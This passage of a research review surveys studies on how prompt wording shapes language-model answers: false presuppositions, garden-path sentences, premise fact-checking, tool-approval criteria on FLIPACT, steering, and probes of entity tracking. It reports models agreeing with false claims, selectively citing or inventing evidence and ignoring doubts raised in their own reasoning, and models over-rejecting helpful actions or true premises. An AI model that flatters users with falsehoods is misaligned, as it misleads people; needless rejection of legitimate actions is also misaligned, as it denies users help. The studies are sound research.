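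How firmly the user states the premise also matters. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and wrote five requests for each that presuppose the claim with increasing force. One false claim is that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile, when it is actually west of it. The table gives the five forms, with dots in place of the claim, and the percentage of false claims that two of the models contradicted.

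| Level | Form of the request | GPT-OSS 20B, reasoning off | Qwen3 32B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, neutral | "Can you verify whether …?" | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| 1, mild | "It has come to my attention that …; can you tell me more about this?" | 59.4% | 70.5% |
| 2, unequivocal | "It is widely accepted that … Can you provide further evidence backing this claim?" | 47.9% | 67.9% |
| 3, writing request | "I have found credible sources stating that …", then a request for an article confirming it | 30.0% | 61.3% |
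| 4, writing demand | "Compile a comprehensive report confirming that …" | 15.5% | 52.9% |

Accuracy on true claims instead rose between levels 0 and 4, from 46.8% to 75.7% for GPT-OSS 20B and from 66.9% to 87.2% for Qwen3 32B. The stronger wording therefore made the models more likely to agree with a claim, whether or not it was true. If the test had included only true claims, the same wording would have seemed to improve their answers.

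The last two levels also change the task. A model that writes a one-sided report on demand may be following an instruction, as a person might argue an assigned side in a debate. The first three levels are all questions, so they measure the premise's effect more cleanly. Across those three, GPT-OSS 20B fell by 25 percentage points and Qwen3 32B by 11.

Letting the models reason before they answered raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, but they still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, averaged over the five levels. They also gave fewer neutral answers, so their wrong answers tended to be more confident. The tests date from December 2025 and January 2026, and the models, which included GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind the best ones now available.

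Sathyanathan and colleagues then read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed some uncertainty in its written reasoning. In 43%, it selected supporting facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented the evidence. About 12% contained invented evidence, nearly all of it at the two writing levels. In some responses, the model had apparently produced reasons to doubt the claim and then written an answer that ignored them.

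These percentages are for factual claims, such as one about the Sphinx, which a model can compare with what it learned in training. When a user describes a physical scene, saying that a cup is sealed at the top or that a car is in the driveway, the model usually has no other source and should accept the premise. The 15.5% therefore doesn't estimate how often a model would accept a wrong description of a scene. With scenes too, a model may well agree more readily with a premise the more firmly the wording takes it for granted. But the researchers scored only the responses, so the results don't show whether the wording changed what a model represented or only its readiness to contradict the user.

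### "Thinks" and "looks for"

A single verb can also introduce a premise. "John knows the book is in the box" presupposes that the book is there. Replacing "knows" with "thinks" removes that presupposition, and some linguists argue that "thinks" weakly implies that the book is not there. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of "thinks" on 41 open-weight models by comparing it with "looks for", not "knows".

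In each story, one character puts an object in one location, such as a box, and a second character moves it to another, such as a basket. The first character either sees the move or is away. The story then breaks off at "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the", and the researchers recorded the log-odds of the first location over the second as the next word. Twelve scenarios, each in 16 versions, gave 192 passages. The researchers compared the results with answers from 613 people, who had each completed one passage.

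The verb at the end of the story affected the answers of both people and models, although John saw the same things in either version and so should believe the book is in the same place. People named the first location more often after "thinks" than after "looks for", with a fitted effect of 1.02 in log-odds, or about 2.8 times the odds. The median effect among the models was almost the same, 1.08, though individual models varied widely and a few had effects in the opposite direction.

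The models were much less sensitive to whether John had seen the move, which should decide the answer. Only 14 of the 41 showed a statistically reliable effect. The best models chose the correct location 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. Trott and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the hint in "thinks" from how people use the word, while keeping track of who saw what may require a model of the situation. The results fit this explanation, but next-word probabilities can't confirm it. Researchers have looked for characters' beliefs more directly in hidden states. The 41 models also didn't include the large closed ones, which might do better.

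### An event the sentence never reports

Readers of "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" at first take the deer to be what the man hunted. At "ran" they have to reinterpret the sentence, because "the deer" is the subject of a new clause and "hunted" has no object. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. Even after correcting their interpretation, readers can still believe that the man hunted the deer and it ran away.

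To find out what keeps the extra event alive, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, asked people and models questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" They varied the sentences in three ways:

- They reversed the clauses, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which removes the misleading order.
- They replaced the deer with a child, which a man is unlikely to hunt.
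- They used verbs such as "wash" that are complete without an object. In "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", the boy washed himself.

The human participants each read one sentence, shown one word every half second. They correctly answered 95.4% of simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but only 37.0% of the questions about the misreading. An implausible object helped them more than reversing the clauses did. For plausible pairs such as the man and the deer, reversing the clauses made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.065).

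In that last result, the researchers counted "yes" as wrong, although they note that the accurate answer to the deer question is "not necessarily". If a man is hunting and a deer runs into the woods, he may well be hunting the deer. Many people drew this conclusion even from the reversed sentence, which is hard to misread, so part of the low score reflects a sensible guess. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) reports a related finding from another comprehension test, where people and weaker models both had particular trouble with questions involving inferences that may be reasonable. The washing sentences are a fairer test of misreading because "no" is the correct answer, and reversing their clauses had a clear effect.

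The models' accuracy rose and fell across the conditions much as people's did, even though models receive the whole sentence at once and don't need to settle on an interpretation partway through. The strongest model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78% accuracy, followed by Gemma-2-27B at 74%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

A second task gives better evidence that the wording changed how the models represented the event. Amouyal and colleagues asked models to split each sentence in two. The correct answer for the example is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Nearly all the models did this correctly more than 90% of the time when the clauses were reversed. They did worse with the garden-path order, and their typical mistake was to write that the man hunted the deer. The models could have guessed this with either order, so guessing can't easily explain the difference.

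The image generator DALL-E 3 made a similar mistake. It drew the boy washing the dog when given the garden-path sentence about them, but drew a boy washing himself when given the reversed sentence. The language model's probability of answering a question correctly also predicted whether it would split the same sentence correctly, with an average AUROC of about 0.70. The three tasks seem to share a source of error, but they all measure outputs, so they don't locate the extra event in a model's hidden states.

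### The costs of checking premises

Models should check premises because users who hold a false belief seldom ask whether it is true, and an answer that builds on the belief will tend to strengthen it. This could do harm when the question is about cancer treatment. A false premise can also make an answer meaningless. For example, no year is a correct answer to a test question about when Anne Frank gave birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe.

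That question comes from one of four benchmarks used in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, August 2026). In a common method, a model lists a question's presuppositions, fact-checks each one, and then either answers the question or corrects the user. The paper compares several such methods on questions with false premises and on ordinary questions, scoring each response from 1 to 5. On ordinary questions, a low score means the model challenged a true premise.

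In almost every setting, the methods that did better on questions with false premises did worse on ordinary questions. When the model answered without any instructions about premises, it did best on ordinary questions and especially poorly on those with false premises. First asking the model whether the question contained a false assumption had roughly the opposite effect.

Which approach is better overall depends on how common false premises are. The researchers labelled 100 real questions from users of chatbots and found a false premise in about 13. If V_F is a method's average score on false-premise questions and V_T its average on ordinary ones, its expected score is

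0.13 V_F + 0.87 V_T

A method that loses one point on ordinary questions would have to gain about 6.7 points (0.87/0.13) on the others to make up for the loss, but the scale allows a gain of at most 4. By this measure, answering directly was the best method.

Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the fact-checking step by giving models the correct list of presuppositions and asking only whether each was true. On the cancer questions, Gemini 3 Flash, working from memory with reasoning off, rejected 93% of the false presuppositions but also 67% of the true ones. Qwen2.5-7B, with all the source documents supplied, rejected every false one and 93% of the true ones. Subtracting the second rate from the first, as in the selectivity measure for the car wash pairs, gives 0.26 for Gemini and 0.07 for Qwen. Gemini did much better on simple factual questions like the one about Anne Frank, where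 with web search it rejected 94% of the false presuppositions and 24% of the true ones, a difference of 0.70. A good enough checker might therefore avoid most of the trade-off, but the ones tested mainly rejected what they couldn't confirm.

The weighting is open to dispute. The sample of 100 questions is small enough that the true rate of false premises could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. The researchers expect false premises to be more common in fields such as medicine and law, where users know less. The formula also treats a needless correction as being as harmful as an unchallenged falsehood. If leaving a false belief about cancer in place did seven times as much harm, the two kinds of question would carry about equal weight, and a checker that errs towards rejecting premises would look much better.

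Fact-checking helps less with a described scene, because no document records which way up a friend's cup is. A model can instead consider whether an ordinary object would fit the description, or ask the user. Some people suggested asking the user in the case of the car wash question, but Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, objected that a model that kept asking about users' purposes "would get annoying really quickly". One question would settle which way up the cup is, but a model would ask it only if it had already considered that the cup might be upside down.

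## Rewording the question while the physical state stays the same

If a model recommends a hotplate for food that is already very hot, it may have misread the food's temperature, or it may just tend to say yes. Asking the same question about very cold food can distinguish these explanations. A model that takes the temperature into account should favour the hotplate more for the cold food, even if it answers "Yes" both times. If the log-odds of "Yes" are the same for both foods, the temperature had no effect.

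In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to 1,880 questions about tools, which they call FLIPACT. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3.5-4B recommended a hotplate for both very cold and very hot food, while Qwen3.5-27B instead answered "No" to using a rivet gun both on a joint that was coming apart and on one that was jammed. With reasoning on, each model answered both of its questions correctly.

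### Two tools in two rooms

Each FLIPACT question describes an object's state, gives the goal of returning it to normal, and asks whether using a certain tool is a wise choice. Dong and colleagues represent the state as a whole number v, with 0 as normal. "Slightly", "very" and "dangerously" mean one, two and three steps away from normal. A very dry room is therefore at −2 on the moisture scale, and a dangerously wet room is at +3. A humidifier adds two steps of moisture, while an industrial dehumidifier removes three. The evidence score is the number of steps by which the tool brings the room closer to normal:

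ΔU = |v| − |v + change|

The score in each cell below is the room's distance from normal before the tool is used minus its distance afterward. The correct answer is "Yes" only when this score is above zero.

| | Humidifier (+2) | Industrial dehumidifier (−3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (−2) | 2 − 0 = +2, Yes | 2 − 5 = −3, No |
| Dangerously wet room (+3) | 3 − 5 = −2, No | 3 − 0 = +3, Yes |

As with the car wash pairs, a fixed preference doesn't help. A model that always favours one tool, or always approves of acting in one room, gets only two of the four answers right. A simple classifier also couldn't predict the answers from the words alone. After training on the text of some questions, it scored an AUROC of 0.498 on new situations, which is chance.

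A tool can also overshoot. An ice bath cools a person by two steps, so it would take someone who is slightly hot (+1) to slightly cold (−1). The score is 1 − 1 = 0, and the answer is "No".

The rule is less reliable for these overshoots, because a sensible person would get out of the ice bath early or switch the dehumidifier off. The strengths of the tools are also uncertain. Language models assigned them, and when the researchers had another model rate a sample of 150, its ratings matched exactly in only 67% of cases, though they never differed by more than one step. No people answered the questions, so there is no human score for comparison.

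### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well someone can detect a faint signal from how readily they report one. Dong and colleagues make the same separation by fitting a curve to the share of questions on which a model answers "Yes":

P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

Here σ converts log-odds into a probability. The slope a is the model's sensitivity, which is how much the log-odds of "Yes" rise with each step of the evidence score. The criterion τ is the score at which the probability of "Yes" is one half. The researchers call a model with a high τ conservative because it tends to answer "Yes" to a tool only when the evidence score is high.

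For Qwen3-8B, the sensitivity a is 0.44 and the criterion τ is +2.78. The curve gives a 42% chance of "Yes" to the humidifier in the very dry room, since 0.44 × (2 − 2.78) is −0.34 in log-odds, and an 11% chance in the dangerously wet room. "No" is the more likely answer in both rooms, but the odds of "Yes" are still almost six times as high in the dry one. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of zero, the chances would be 71% and 29%, and the more likely answer would be correct in both rooms.

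Models with similar accuracy can still differ in this way. The older of two Mistral-Small-24B releases scored 61% and the newer 64%, but their criteria were +2.18 and −1.10. The older release answered "Yes" for about 44% of the helpful actions and 22% of the others, and the newer for about 76% and 48%. Subtracting the second rate from the first, as selectivity does for the car wash pairs, gives 22 points for the older release and 28 for the newer. The two releases distinguish the cases about equally well and differ mostly in how readily they answer "Yes".

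### Results for 44 models

Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, 39 of them with reasoning off. They could place the criterion within the range of the evidence scores for 21 of those 39. It was above zero for 18 of the 21, which means those 18 models approved of fewer actions than the rule does. Sensitivity rose with size within most model families, for example from 0.34 for Qwen3-4B to 0.58 for Qwen3-32B. The criterion depended less on size, as the two Mistral releases show. Twelve models had a sensitivity below 0.30, so the object's state had little effect on their answers, whether they mostly said "Yes" or "No".

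The models' answers depended on whether a tool worked in the right direction, but not on how much it helped. Across the 21 models, the median share of "Yes" answers was 13% to 17% for harmful actions and 43% to 52% for helpful ones. The share was not reliably higher for a tool that helped by three steps than for one that helped by one. This might be because a model represents that the room is dry but not how dry it is. It might also represent the degree but not use it to answer, since a tool that helps a little can still be a wise choice.

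Overshoots are the only cases where the degree of the change should affect the answer, yet the models answered "Yes" to 40% of them, nearly the same share as for helpful actions. Their answers may not have taken the degree into account, or may have reflected an assumption that the user would stop in time. The answers did depend on more than the direction of the change. The median share of "Yes" answers fell from 66% to 29% when the prompt said that something the tool needed, such as mains electricity, wasn't available.

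The smooth curve fits the share of "Yes" answers only roughly, because the share jumps once and is otherwise flat. In nine of the 21 models, the share never reached one half, so their τ is an extrapolation. Dong and colleagues use only the sign of τ and its rank among the models.

Reasoning reliably raised sensitivity only in models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. In several larger models, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, it left sensitivity about the same and moved the criterion closer to zero. The hotplate and the rivet gun are examples of these two effects.

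### Five rephrasings and three reversed questions

The question "Is using the humidifier a wise choice?" might make models cautious just because "wise" sets a high standard. To check this, the researchers asked 16 of the models five other versions of the question. The table shows how many models still had a criterion above zero, and the median change in the criterion compared with "wise".

| Key words in the question | Models with τ above zero | Median change in τ |
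|---|---|---|
| "appropriate" | 16 of 16 | −0.63 |
| "should use" | 15 of 16 | −0.54 |
| "the right tool" | 16 of 16 | −0.08 |
| "makes sense" | 16 of 16 | −0.87 |
| "would recommend" | 16 of 16 | −0.15 |

All five rewordings made the typical model somewhat more likely to answer "Yes", but almost none of the models stopped being conservative. The models' ranking by sensitivity stayed much the same, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.94. Changing the answer format affected the ranking more. When the models had to choose between lettered options with "No" listed first, the correlation fell to 0.58.

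In all of these versions, "Yes" means approving of the tool, so a model biased toward answering "No" would seem cautious in every one. To address this, the researchers asked three reversed questions: whether using the tool would be unwise, whether the person should avoid it, and "Is using the tool a mistake?" Here "No" means approval, so a model with that bias would look eager, while a model that is really cautious should still look cautious.

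Let τ_d be the model's caution about acting and b its preference for "No". After converting every answer into approval or disapproval of the tool, the two criteria are

τ_wise = τ_d + b and τ_reversed = τ_d − b

Averaging τ_wise and τ_reversed cancels the preference, b, and leaves the caution, τ_d. Half their difference gives b. The table applies this to four models, using the average τ_reversed across the three reversed questions. Values beyond ±3 lie outside the range of the evidence scores, so only their signs mean much.

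| | τ_wise | τ_reversed | Caution τ_d | Preference for "No" b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | +2.50 | +3.10 | +2.80 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +1.46 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −3.41 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | +3.42 |

These four models look about equally conservative on the original question alone. But Gemma-2-27B rejected the tools however the question was worded, while Qwen3.5-27B answered "No" to most questions regardless of wording, as did two smaller Qwen3.5 models. The other 12 of the 16 models had a positive τ_d, although five of them gave mixed or unusable results on some of the reversed questions.

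The method assumes that "wise" and "a mistake" are opposites, which isn't quite true. Someone could reasonably think that using a rivet gun on a loose joint is neither, and answer "No" to both questions without preferring the word "No". So b may include some lukewarm judgements. Results from JEV, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability instead of text, also suggest that caution can arise without a preferred word. JEV had a criterion of +1.35, but reversing the statement it judged revealed no detectable bias.

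### What steering changed

Dong and colleagues next tried to move the criterion without changing sensitivity. They trained a linear probe to predict a model's own "Yes" and "No" answers on FLIPACT, then steered the model along the probe's direction while it answered other questions. On When2Call, which tests whether a model correctly decides when to call a software tool, steering made all five models in the main experiment more likely to act. Mistral-Small-24B called the tool on 55% of questions, up from 37%. Its accuracy fell by 3 points because half of the questions required it not to call the tool.

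Sensitivity on When2Call stayed within 25% of its original value, but the researchers had considered only steering strengths that met this condition. In a more convincing test on FLIPACT itself, they chose the strength that gave the best accuracy on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Steering moved the criteria of Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B towards zero, changed their sensitivity by only a few hundredths, and raised their accuracy by 2.6 and 1.6 points.

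Steering on When2Call made 11 of 16 models significantly readier to act, but only four also passed the researchers' other checks, which included a comparison with random directions. The probe's direction depended on the question's wording. In three Qwen models, refitting the probe with the "unwise" question gave a direction almost at right angles to the original. If the original direction had represented readiness to act, or the word "Yes", refitting should have recovered it with the same or the opposite sign.

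The researchers also trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. The training raised Qwen3-8B's approval of tools by 30 percentage points on the original question but lowered it by 11 on the reversed questions. By the same averaging as before, about 9 points of the 30-point rise came from readiness to act and 20 from a preference for "Yes". The word preference also accounted for more of the change in the other three models.

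The training barely changed how well Qwen3-8B distinguished the states. In pairs of questions about the same tool in two states, the model leaned more towards "Yes" for the right state 69% of the time before training and 68% to 69% of the time afterwards.

### Asking for the wrong moment

Rewording a question can also change which state the model treats as the one to report. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) studies spatial reasoning in models that accept images, but it tests this effect with simple arithmetic and no images or scene. In one example, a register starts at 9 (S0), and the model must add 4, giving 13 (S1), and then remove 4, giving 9 again (S2).

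For each of these 96 programs, the researchers asked for each of the three values in four ways. The shortest wording gave only a label, such as "TARGET: S1". Another described the moment in words, such as "immediately after Action 1 but before Action 2". A third kept the label and defined all three states. The fourth kept the definitions and added a reminder, such as "Do not return S2. Return S1 only." The table shows how many of the 96 answers Qwen3.5-9B got right.

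| Wording | Start (S0) | After first action (S1) | End (S2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 47 | 0 | 92 |
| Moment described in words | 96 | 96 | 88 |
| Label with definitions | 96 | 96 | 75 |
| Definitions and reminder | 96 | 96 | 74 |

All three clearer wordings fixed every error on the first two targets, and they did the same for the 4B and 27B versions of the model. When the prompt identified a state only by its label, the models had tended to give the final value regardless of which state it named. Qwen3.5-27B always did this, and it got 33 of the 96 starting values right only because those programs ended on the same number they started with.

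The longer wordings made Qwen3.5-9B less accurate on the final value, and its errors there were of a different kind. All 22 of its wrong answers with the reminder were numbers that the register never held, so the model probably identified the right state but got the sum wrong. Extra text may have disrupted it more easily because it had to answer without writing out any steps. The 27B model got every final value right under all four wordings.

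In the image experiments, stating the starting count helped more than clarifying the question had. Qwen3.5-9B counted the objects in a picture correctly in 100 of 160 cases. When a separate prompt asked for the count after two hypothetical changes, it got 50 of those 100 wrong. Adding the starting count to the prompt corrected all 50, but it also corrected all 54 errors in cases where the model had miscounted the picture. The model no longer needed the picture once the prompt contained the number, so the corrections don't show that its hidden states contained the right count during the failed attempts.

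How the prompt presented the fact also mattered. In 47 other scenes, the model had to say how two objects were related after reversing one axis, such as left and right. Qwen3.5-9B got 11 right without help and 37 when the prompt stated the original relation. When the same relation appeared as an entry in an unrelated register, it got 9 right. The benefit therefore came from presenting the relation as a fact about the objects, not from the word "left" being in the prompt. The 4B model gained nothing from either version.

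### Which option is right, and which are wrong

The experiments described so far mostly measure models' answers. In two others, researchers looked for the effect of wording in hidden states and then changed those states, though neither experiment used physical scenes. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B multiple-choice exam questions, many of them medical. One version of each prompt asked which option was correct, and the other asked which options were incorrect. Both versions have the same answer key, but the models often got a question right in only one of them.

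To compare the two versions, the researchers ended every prompt with a new token that had no learned meaning, so any difference in its hidden state had to come from the text before it. The states for the two versions were mixed together in the early layers, clearly separate in the middle layers and less separate towards the end. Some separation is expected, since the prompts contain different instructions and ask for different outputs.

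The researchers then copied the token's hidden states from one version of a prompt into the other, across layers 11 to 20 in Qwen and 21 to 40 in GLM. Accuracy rose by between 0.9 and 4.4 percentage points, depending on the model, the exam and the direction of the swap. Answers to the two versions also became more consistent. Among the general-knowledge questions that GLM got right in at least one version, the share it got right in both rose from 73% to 78%. Replacing the states with zeros or random numbers disrupted the responses much more than copying did, so the content of the copied states mattered.

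It isn't clear what the swap carried over. If the copied state had contained the instruction to pick the wrong options, a model asked for the right one should have started choosing wrong ones, but its accuracy went up. The original instruction was still in the prompt, where the model could attend to it. The scoring may also have contributed to the increase. Gao and colleagues ran two variants of each prompt and counted ties as wrong, so a question counted as correct only if both variants were right. A swap that only made the variants more consistent could raise that score.

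### Sympathetic and condemning accounts

*Decoded but Unused* (2026) examines moral verdicts on 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. Each dilemma has a sympathetic and a condemning account of the same event, followed by a question about whether the actions were justified. The experiment compares the pretrained version of Gemma-3-4B, which was trained only to predict text, with the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests.

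A probe could tell the sympathetic accounts from the condemning ones with 92% accuracy in the pretrained model and 97% in the tuned one. But the account changed the log-odds of a "Yes" verdict by an average of only 0.04 in the pretrained model, compared with 12.18 in the tuned one. The title therefore describes only the pretrained model, which encoded the difference between the accounts without measurably using it.

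In the tuned model, patching shows that the information affects the verdict. Copying the last token's hidden state at layer 20 from the sympathetic run into the condemning one reproduced 52% of the difference between their verdicts, and copying in the opposite direction reproduced 89%. Disabling ten specific attention heads removed 59% of the effect, while disabling ten random heads removed none.

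*Shingeki no Features*, a smaller study of 40 *Attack on Titan* dilemmas with Gemma 3 4B, had much less success with steering. Its probes detected the type of account with up to 80% accuracy after controlling for writing style, but steering along the average difference between the accounts recovered less than 5% of the gap in verdicts. One likely reason is that a single direction transfers less information than patching does. *Decoded but Unused* supports this, since removing four directions at layer 20 shrank the gap by 76%. However, *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports that a single direction for the style of moral reasoning did change the answers of three other models.

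The two accounts of a dilemma differ much more than "wise" and "a mistake" do. They describe the same event with different details and sometimes a different narrator, so a person might reasonably reach different verdicts after reading them. A changed verdict is therefore harder to call an error than a changed answer about a humidifier in a dry room.

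## Probes that look for the states of objects in hidden activations

In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas trained linear probes on BART and T5, two small language models that had learned only from text. Some of the test texts gave instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids, and the probe predicted what each beaker then held. According to Andreas, it was right about 75% of the time, but assuming that no beaker's contents changed would have been right 63% of the time. On transcripts of text adventure games, where players open doors and pick things up, the probe scored 95% to 97%. Andreas suspects that the probe mostly found the latest statements about each object and what they implied, which is less than a model of the whole scene.

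Kim and Schuster followed in 2023 with a stricter test. Each prompt lists the contents of several boxes, then describes objects being put in, taken out or moved between boxes. The model has to give the current contents of one box. *Grid-Bench* (2026) notes that the task distinguishes boxes whose contents changed from those whose contents stayed the same, which exposes a model that always gives the original contents. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that early models had limited success and that training on computer code helped. More recently, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) used stories to test for the ability, found it in much smaller models, and reported that large enough models do better than people. Those results concern only the models' outputs, but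 other researchers have looked inside models to see how they track objects.

### How a model links an object to its box

One prompt from Tang and colleagues begins with the apple in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, the clock and the jar in Box 2, and one object in each of four more boxes. The user then puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2 and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", so the model should name the peach, the watch and the apple.

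The peach is the simplest case because it never moves. Four groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, connect it to the answer:

1. In the early layers, heads at the first "1" attend to the phrase about the peach and record where the peach comes in the order of mention.
2. When the question mentions Box 1, heads at that later "1" attend to the earlier one and copy the record.
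3. Heads at the last token, "the", attend to the question's "1" and copy the record again.
4. In the later layers, other heads at the last token use the record to find the word "peach" and raise its score.

The first three steps pass along a position in the text, which researchers call a binding ID or an ordering ID. The word "peach" enters only at the last step. Tang and colleagues tested this by copying hidden states from a prompt with different objects in a different order. When they did this in the middle layers, the model named the object at the corresponding position in the prompt it was given.

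Information about the watch reaches the answer in much the same way, through partly different attention heads. But CodeLlama-13B, the model that Tang and colleagues studied most, doesn't combine the two routes well. When a single sentence in the prompt put something into a box, the model gave the full contents only 19% of the time. It usually named only the original objects or only the added ones.

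When the apple moves to Box 1, the model marks "apple" as removed and marks Box 1 as containing it. Tang and colleagues found both marks with probes and could change the model's answers by erasing the marks. They couldn't trace the attention heads that act on the removal mark, so it isn't clear exactly how the model weighs one mark against the other.

### Whether the model updates the scene as it goes

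A model could keep a running record of the boxes as it reads. Some hidden state after the sentence about the apple would then contain the current location of every object, whatever the user asks next. Alternatively, the model could gather the relevant information from the earlier sentences only when it reaches the question.

Tang and colleagues trained two main sets of probes on the hidden state of the last token. The first set predicted which box each object was in, and the second predicted only whether each object was in the box that the question was about. On objects that the prompt mentioned, the first set scored below 30% (chance is about 12%) and the second scored nearly 90% (chance is 50%). A third set could identify which objects the prompt had mentioned. The hidden state therefore contained information about the other objects, but not in a form that let a linear probe reliably match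 them to their boxes. The larger Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

These probes read one token at a time because a decoder that combines hidden states from several sentences could do some of the tracking itself. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) reconstructs the state after every sentence of a story, and therefore distinguishes between what one hidden state reveals and what several reveal together.

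A running record might instead be stored at the earlier tokens, where each sentence describes a change. Tang and colleagues also trained probes at the box numbers in those sentences to read each box's current contents. These probes were 88% accurate, but most objects aren't in any given box, so a probe can score well by nearly always answering "no". The probes found only 29% of the objects that were in the box, and only 13% of the objects they placed there belonged there. At the last token, accuracy was almost the same, 89%, but the probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there belonged there.

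Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant statements in parallel. If it instead worked through the changes in order at the last token, one after another in successive layers, the box's earlier contents would be easiest to read in earlier layers. They found no such sequence.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the models did poorly on the task in the format used for probing, which had no solved examples. After one change to a box, Llama-3.1-70B gave the box's exact contents 29% of the time in this format, compared with 91% when the prompt included two solved examples. A model may keep a better record of the contents in a format it handles well. The record could also take a form that a linear probe can't read.

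*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reached a similar conclusion without probes. In its prompts, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the user swaps the contents. Patching in Gemma-2-9B showed that information about the sock travels straight from its original mention to the answer. It would be expected to travel through the updated Box R if the model had rewritten the scene after the swap. Information about the swap travels separately and determines which original mention the model uses.

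Oh and Demberg found 38 attention heads, out of 672, that could answer 89% of these questions correctly by themselves. The full model answered all of them correctly, and random sets of 38 heads answered 34% correctly. The researchers then copied the attention pattern of one group of these heads from a prompt with the opposite arrangement. The score for "rabbit" rose by 6.79, because the heads now attended to the original contents of the wrong box. In a control where the other prompt had the same arrangement but contained an egg, the score for "egg" rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore mostly determine where the model attends, and contribute little information about what is there.

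### How the question affects what the model represents

These two accounts differ on what a user's wording could affect. If the model kept a running record, it would finish representing the scene before it reached a question at the end of the prompt. No token can attend to later ones, so rewording that question could change how the model used the record but not the record itself.

If the model instead gathers facts when it reaches the question, the question helps determine what it represents. Asking about Box 1 leads it to gather the facts about that box's contents and leaves the facts about Box 2 scattered across the prompt. Similarly, asking "Should I walk or drive?" might not lead a model to gather what the prompt implies about the car, whereas asking how to get the car to the car wash might. The box experiments don't test this. They are also easier in one respect, because the prompt states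 what each box contains, while the model has to infer the car's location.

The order of a prompt could matter for the same reason. If the question comes first, the tokens that describe the scene can attend to it, so the model could use the question as it processes each sentence. Tang and colleagues always put the question last.

If models gather facts only when they reach the question, a probe might find the car's location at the last token after one question but not after another, even though the earlier tokens contained the same information in both cases.

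### Removing an object from the wrong box

Tang and colleagues erased the model's mark for a removed object by deleting the part of the hidden states that their probes used. Erasing it at the word for the object, in the early layers, made the model name the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. The mark that affects the answer therefore seems to indicate that the object is gone, but not which box it left.

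In the original task this did no harm, because no two boxes contained the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues predicted that the model would fail when the box did matter, and they wrote 300 prompts for each of three such situations. The table shows how often the object wrongly disappeared from the box in the question, and how many of those failures they fixed by erasing the mark.

| Situation | Object disappeared, CodeLlama-13B | Object disappeared, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
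|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the user removes "the hat from Box 0" | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the user removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The user removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The first situation has a false premise, because you can't remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it. A person might assume the user meant Box 3 and also conclude the hat was gone. The two pills are a better test, because nothing in that prompt needs correcting and the pill in Box 3 should obviously stay there.

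Here the wrong answer came with an identifiable internal state, and changing that state often corrected the answer. The repair rates are somewhat inflated, because each comes from the layer that worked best. The 50% in the last row is very weak evidence, because the larger model failed on only about three of those prompts. That low failure rate also shows that the larger model can take the order of events into account, at least when the user puts the object back.

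### What a sentence about a change leaves behind

The experiments so far concern the information a model uses, but a model could also store the result of a change without using it. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, tested this with prompts that swap the contents of two boxes. For every token, a model stores a key, which helps determine whether later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive if they do. The researchers let three models process a whole prompt normally, then blocked the question from attending to the sentences about what the boxes contained, so that it could attend only to the sentence about the swap.

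That sentence names two boxes and no objects, so a model could name the right object only if it had stored something about the contents while processing the swap. The unmodified models named the right object at most 6% of the time. Wu and Shomali then trained a small add-on that changed how the models read the stored keys and values when processing the question, without changing the keys and values themselves. With it, the models answered between 75% and 100% of the questions correctly. When the researchers instead trained the add-on with the whole prompt visible, the models never answered more than 25% correctly in the same test.

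A second experiment shows that the model normally uses this stored information to find which line to read, and then takes the number from that line. Wu and Shomali used short programs, such as one where b is 18, c is 20 and a = b + 1, so that a is 19. They replaced the keys and values of the last line with those from a program that had the same numbers but the line a = c + 1. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 21 in 64% of cases, up from less than 1%. When the researchers also blocked the line that gives c its value, the model never answered 21.

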